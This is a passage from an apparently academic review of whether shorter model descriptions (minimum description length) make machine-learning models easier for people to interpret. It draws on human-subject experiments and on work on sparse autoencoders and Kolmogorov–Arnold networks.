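In this framework, the complexity of an explanation is the sum of two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to state the diagram and the functions in its boxes. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate those functions to concepts that a particular person understands. Under the resulting parsimony criterion, rewriting a network in a shorter form without changing what it computes improves the explanation if and only if the reduction in representation complexity is at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity.

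Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation part for a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 features. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

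Separating the paths removes eight weights and a wire, and nothing in the separate paths is harder to interpret, so the criterion favours separating them. Gauderis and colleagues consider the exact constants less important than the direction of the change. But if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits to describe, the single matrix would have the shortest description.

The framework relies on further assumptions for larger networks. To argue that the diagram can stay manageable, Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into a polynomial number of functions with a few inputs each. A polynomial number can still be far too many to read, and the theorem does not show that a trained network contains such a split. The sum of the two parts of the complexity is also only an upper bound on the length of the best explanation, so lowering the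 sum may not shorten that explanation.

The most demanding assumption in Gauderis and colleagues' proof is that the code never gives a shorter length to a network that is harder to interpret. If this holds, they prove, every shorter representation satisfies the criterion. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations, hoping that the regularities a network uses resemble human concepts. The proof does not depend on this resemblance, but choosing a code that meets the assumption requires knowing beforehand which representations people find easier to interpret.

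## Whether a shorter description is easier for people to understand

Many researchers assume that a shorter model is easier to interpret. *GENSR* (2026), a paper on finding formulas that fit data, treats formulas with fewer tokens as more readable. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, reviewed work on discovering equations and found that most researchers equate interpretability with sparsity, usually without defining it. Experiments with human readers only partly support the assumption.

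### Two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Its predictions were the same in every condition, so only the presentation could make people behave differently.

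The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and those shown a model guessed what it would predict for new apartments. People who saw a two-input model with its coefficients came closest to the model's predictions. People who saw an eight-input model with its coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. The two models were almost equally accurate, so a description-length criterion would normally choose the two-input model, which was also easier to simulate.

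The shorter model had no such advantage in the other tests. Participants would have made smaller errors by adopting the model's predictions. They said they were more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but they followed it no more closely. Visible coefficients also made one large error harder to notice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not, and the number of inputs made no significant difference.

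A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. The effect of showing the coefficients disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. People who can predict a model's output can therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong.

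The benefit of fewer inputs may also be specific to simulation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to identify the more accurate model from explanations of its predictions and found no evidence that the number of features in the explanation mattered.

### New concepts cost more time than extra lines

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, a subject nobody knew about beforehand. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed input would affect it. The researchers analysed data from 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated change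 in response time, in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of defined by name | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Concepts had a significant effect in both subjects, length in only one, and repetition in neither. More complex rules slowed readers down, but none of the changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

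The result for named concepts is awkward for MDL, because defining a concept once and then using its name is a standard way to shorten a description. If a concept has three terms and occurs ten times, writing it out each time takes 30 terms, while a definition with ten references takes 14. But if it occurs only twice, as in this experiment, both versions take six. Participants also had little opportunity to get used to a name, and someone who saw it hundreds of times might well benefit. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts sometimes made rules faster to use, provided people recognized the concepts.

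### Counting the steps

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations needed to work out a model's answer by hand. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked out the answer of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, then said what each answer would be for a slightly different input, without recalculating everything. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on either task.

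| Model | Original input correct, per cent | Changed input correct, per cent | Both correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

In a study by Slack and colleagues, people took longer as a model's number of operations rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose only for decision trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the type of model could also explain the difficulty.

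### Formulas, rules and features

For formulas, the kind of symbol seems to matter more than the number of symbols. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stayed within bounds. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a score out of 100:

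score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of such operations

By this score, sin(cos(x)), which has three symbols, loses 12.9 points, and a sum of 15 variables, which has 29, loses 12.8. The two are therefore about equally hard by this score, although a code that counts symbols would make the sum almost ten times as long. The comparison is rough, because the score explains only about half of the variation between groups of formulas. Still, it suggests why exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which did well by symbol count in Desmond's search, is unattractive to a reader.

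*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas longer than about 10 or 20 symbols may be hard to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a much longer formula, which predicts loan defaults from a product of powers of 42 features. They reduced it to a rule that lists seven features and, for each, only whether a high or low value raises the risk. Finance professionals and AI researchers found simplified versions more readable, but whether they preferred rules, equations or scorecards depended on their profession. These judgements of readability may not reflect how well people could use the rules.

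No published experiment seems to have varied the description length of a KAN or a language model's features and then measured how well people understood the result. The closest evidence is indirect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) compared the features of SAEs for image models with human-labelled concepts. Dictionaries of moderate size matched the concepts best, which is consistent with the intermediate width that minimized description length for handwritten digits.

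Individual weights are easier to interpret in sparse language models than in dense ones, but most are still hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether an interpretation of a single non-zero weight also held on new text. The interpretation held for 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the sampled weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones.

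### The case for brevity

A shorter description leaves less to check when someone has to trace an error. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers read a small circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. They saw that it averages a signal over all the preceding text, predicted from this that long lists would cause errors, and confirmed the prediction on the full model. However, they chose to interpret tasks that seemed simple, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

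A description-length penalty also makes an explanation less likely to contain arbitrary details. Each additional constant or connection can fit noise in the sample, and a reader may then look for a meaning that isn't there. The parts that remain under the penalty may still be unfamiliar to the reader.

The most practical argument for description length is that a computer can calculate it during training. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took 25 minutes on average to assess two features of an image model. At that rate, one person would need more than 5,000 hours for a dictionary of 25,000 features, and choosing a width means comparing many dictionaries. Some researchers use a language model as the judge instead. In *C²R* (2026), three people checked such a judge on 30 features. Its answers matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation between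 the resulting scores was only 0.74. Although such a judge can be wrong, it estimates what people understand, which description length does not measure.

### Why fewer bits can be harder to read

A compressed text file is shorter than the original text, but people can't read it. A good compressor leaves no visible pattern in its output, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten the file further. People read the decoded model rather than the codewords, but a short message can also decode into something unreadable. For example, the random-subspace code that Blier and Ollivier discuss has a short message but decodes into a full set of non-zero weights.

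A message's length in bits also differs from the load it puts on working memory. Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items at once, counting a familiar group as one item, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Specifying three abbreviations from a list of 1,000 takes 30 bits, while recording nine coin tosses takes 9. By Miller's account, the abbreviations are three items and the coin tosses are nine, so the longer message may be easier to remember.

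Description length also leaves out the work of drawing conclusions. In an example by Slack and colleagues, one input passes through 5 branches of a decision tree and needs 17 operations, while another passes through 10 branches and needs 32, though the tree's description length is the same for both. Similarly, reading the short program that prints the digits of π does not tell anyone the thousandth digit. Extra layers add no bits to the weights of Shaw and colleagues' transformers, but they give a reader more steps to follow. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a human reader. They suggest a measure for observers with limited capacity as future work.

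### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

A network can consist entirely of simple parts and still be hard to understand. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measure the symbolic fidelity of a KAN, the share of its active functions that a short formula can match. They point out that even a network with perfect fidelity can produce a cumbersome overall expression. *CVKAN* (2025) likewise warns that the deeper a KAN is, the harder it is to understand from its parts.

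The growth can be calculated for a KAN with four inputs, five nodes in each hidden layer, one output, and a function as simple as a sine or a square on every connection.

| Hidden layers | Functions in the network | Functions in the written-out formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 130 |
| 3 | 75 | 655 |

The written-out formula repeats each node's expression wherever a later node uses it. Naming the intermediate values avoids the repetition and keeps the description at 75 functions, but the names would be new concepts with no familiar meaning, the kind of complexity that slowed participants most in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. The functions are also nested up to four deep, which the score of Virgolin and colleagues penalizes heavily. Pruning helps with both problems, and a network with few remaining connections may be readable despite its depth.

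Simple rules can accumulate in the same way even when they aren't nested. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network for tabular data whose features correspond to rules averaging 2.4 conditions each. Explaining one prediction can require inspecting 19 rules, or about 46 conditions. The network adds up the rules' effects, so a reader can at least study each rule separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require SAE features to have a similar property, independent additivity.

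### Writing the code in the reader's terms

The usual reply to these objections is to choose a description language in which short descriptions use terms people already understand. MDL permits this if the language is chosen before seeing the data. One could give common functions short codewords, give nested functions long ones, and exclude anything readers can't understand. Gauderis and colleagues' preference for sparse or hierarchical representations is one attempt at such a code.

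Under this reply, the result depends on the reader. Finance professionals and AI researchers disagreed about the best form for the same loan model, so a single code cannot match both groups' preferences. The Kraft inequality also means that giving familiar terms short codewords requires longer ones for other terms, so a code designed for readers may compress the data less well than one designed only for compression.

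Measurements of readability would make the choice less arbitrary, but they are not in bits. Suppose we add a penalty to the description length of sin(cos(x)) for the 12.9 points it loses in the score of Virgolin and colleagues. With 100 observations, the formula has to reduce the mean squared error by 16 per cent to offset this penalty if a point counts as one bit, and by 83 per cent if it counts as ten. Someone has to choose this conversion rate, which plays the same role as beta, so MDL loses the advantage of measuring complexity and error in a single unit.

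A short explanation in familiar words can still be false. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) studies image classifiers that score a list of named concepts and then use these scores to choose a class. Some classifiers were accurate and used few concepts, but the concepts they marked as present were often absent from the image. The paper therefore combines accuracy and sparsity with the share of marked concepts that are actually present. In a study with human participants, this measure tracked trust more closely than the standard ones, although trust is not the same as understanding.

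A fixed vocabulary also limits what people can learn from a model. Rowan and Doostan argue that a scientific model is interpretable when people understand the mechanism behind it, and that a sparse equation may not give them this understanding. They doubt that a discovery can be interpretable when the necessary prior knowledge is missing. If a network has learned a quantity that scientists have no name for, a description in familiar terms must either be long or leave the quantity out. Adding a new term would shorten the description, but readers would first have to learn what the term means.
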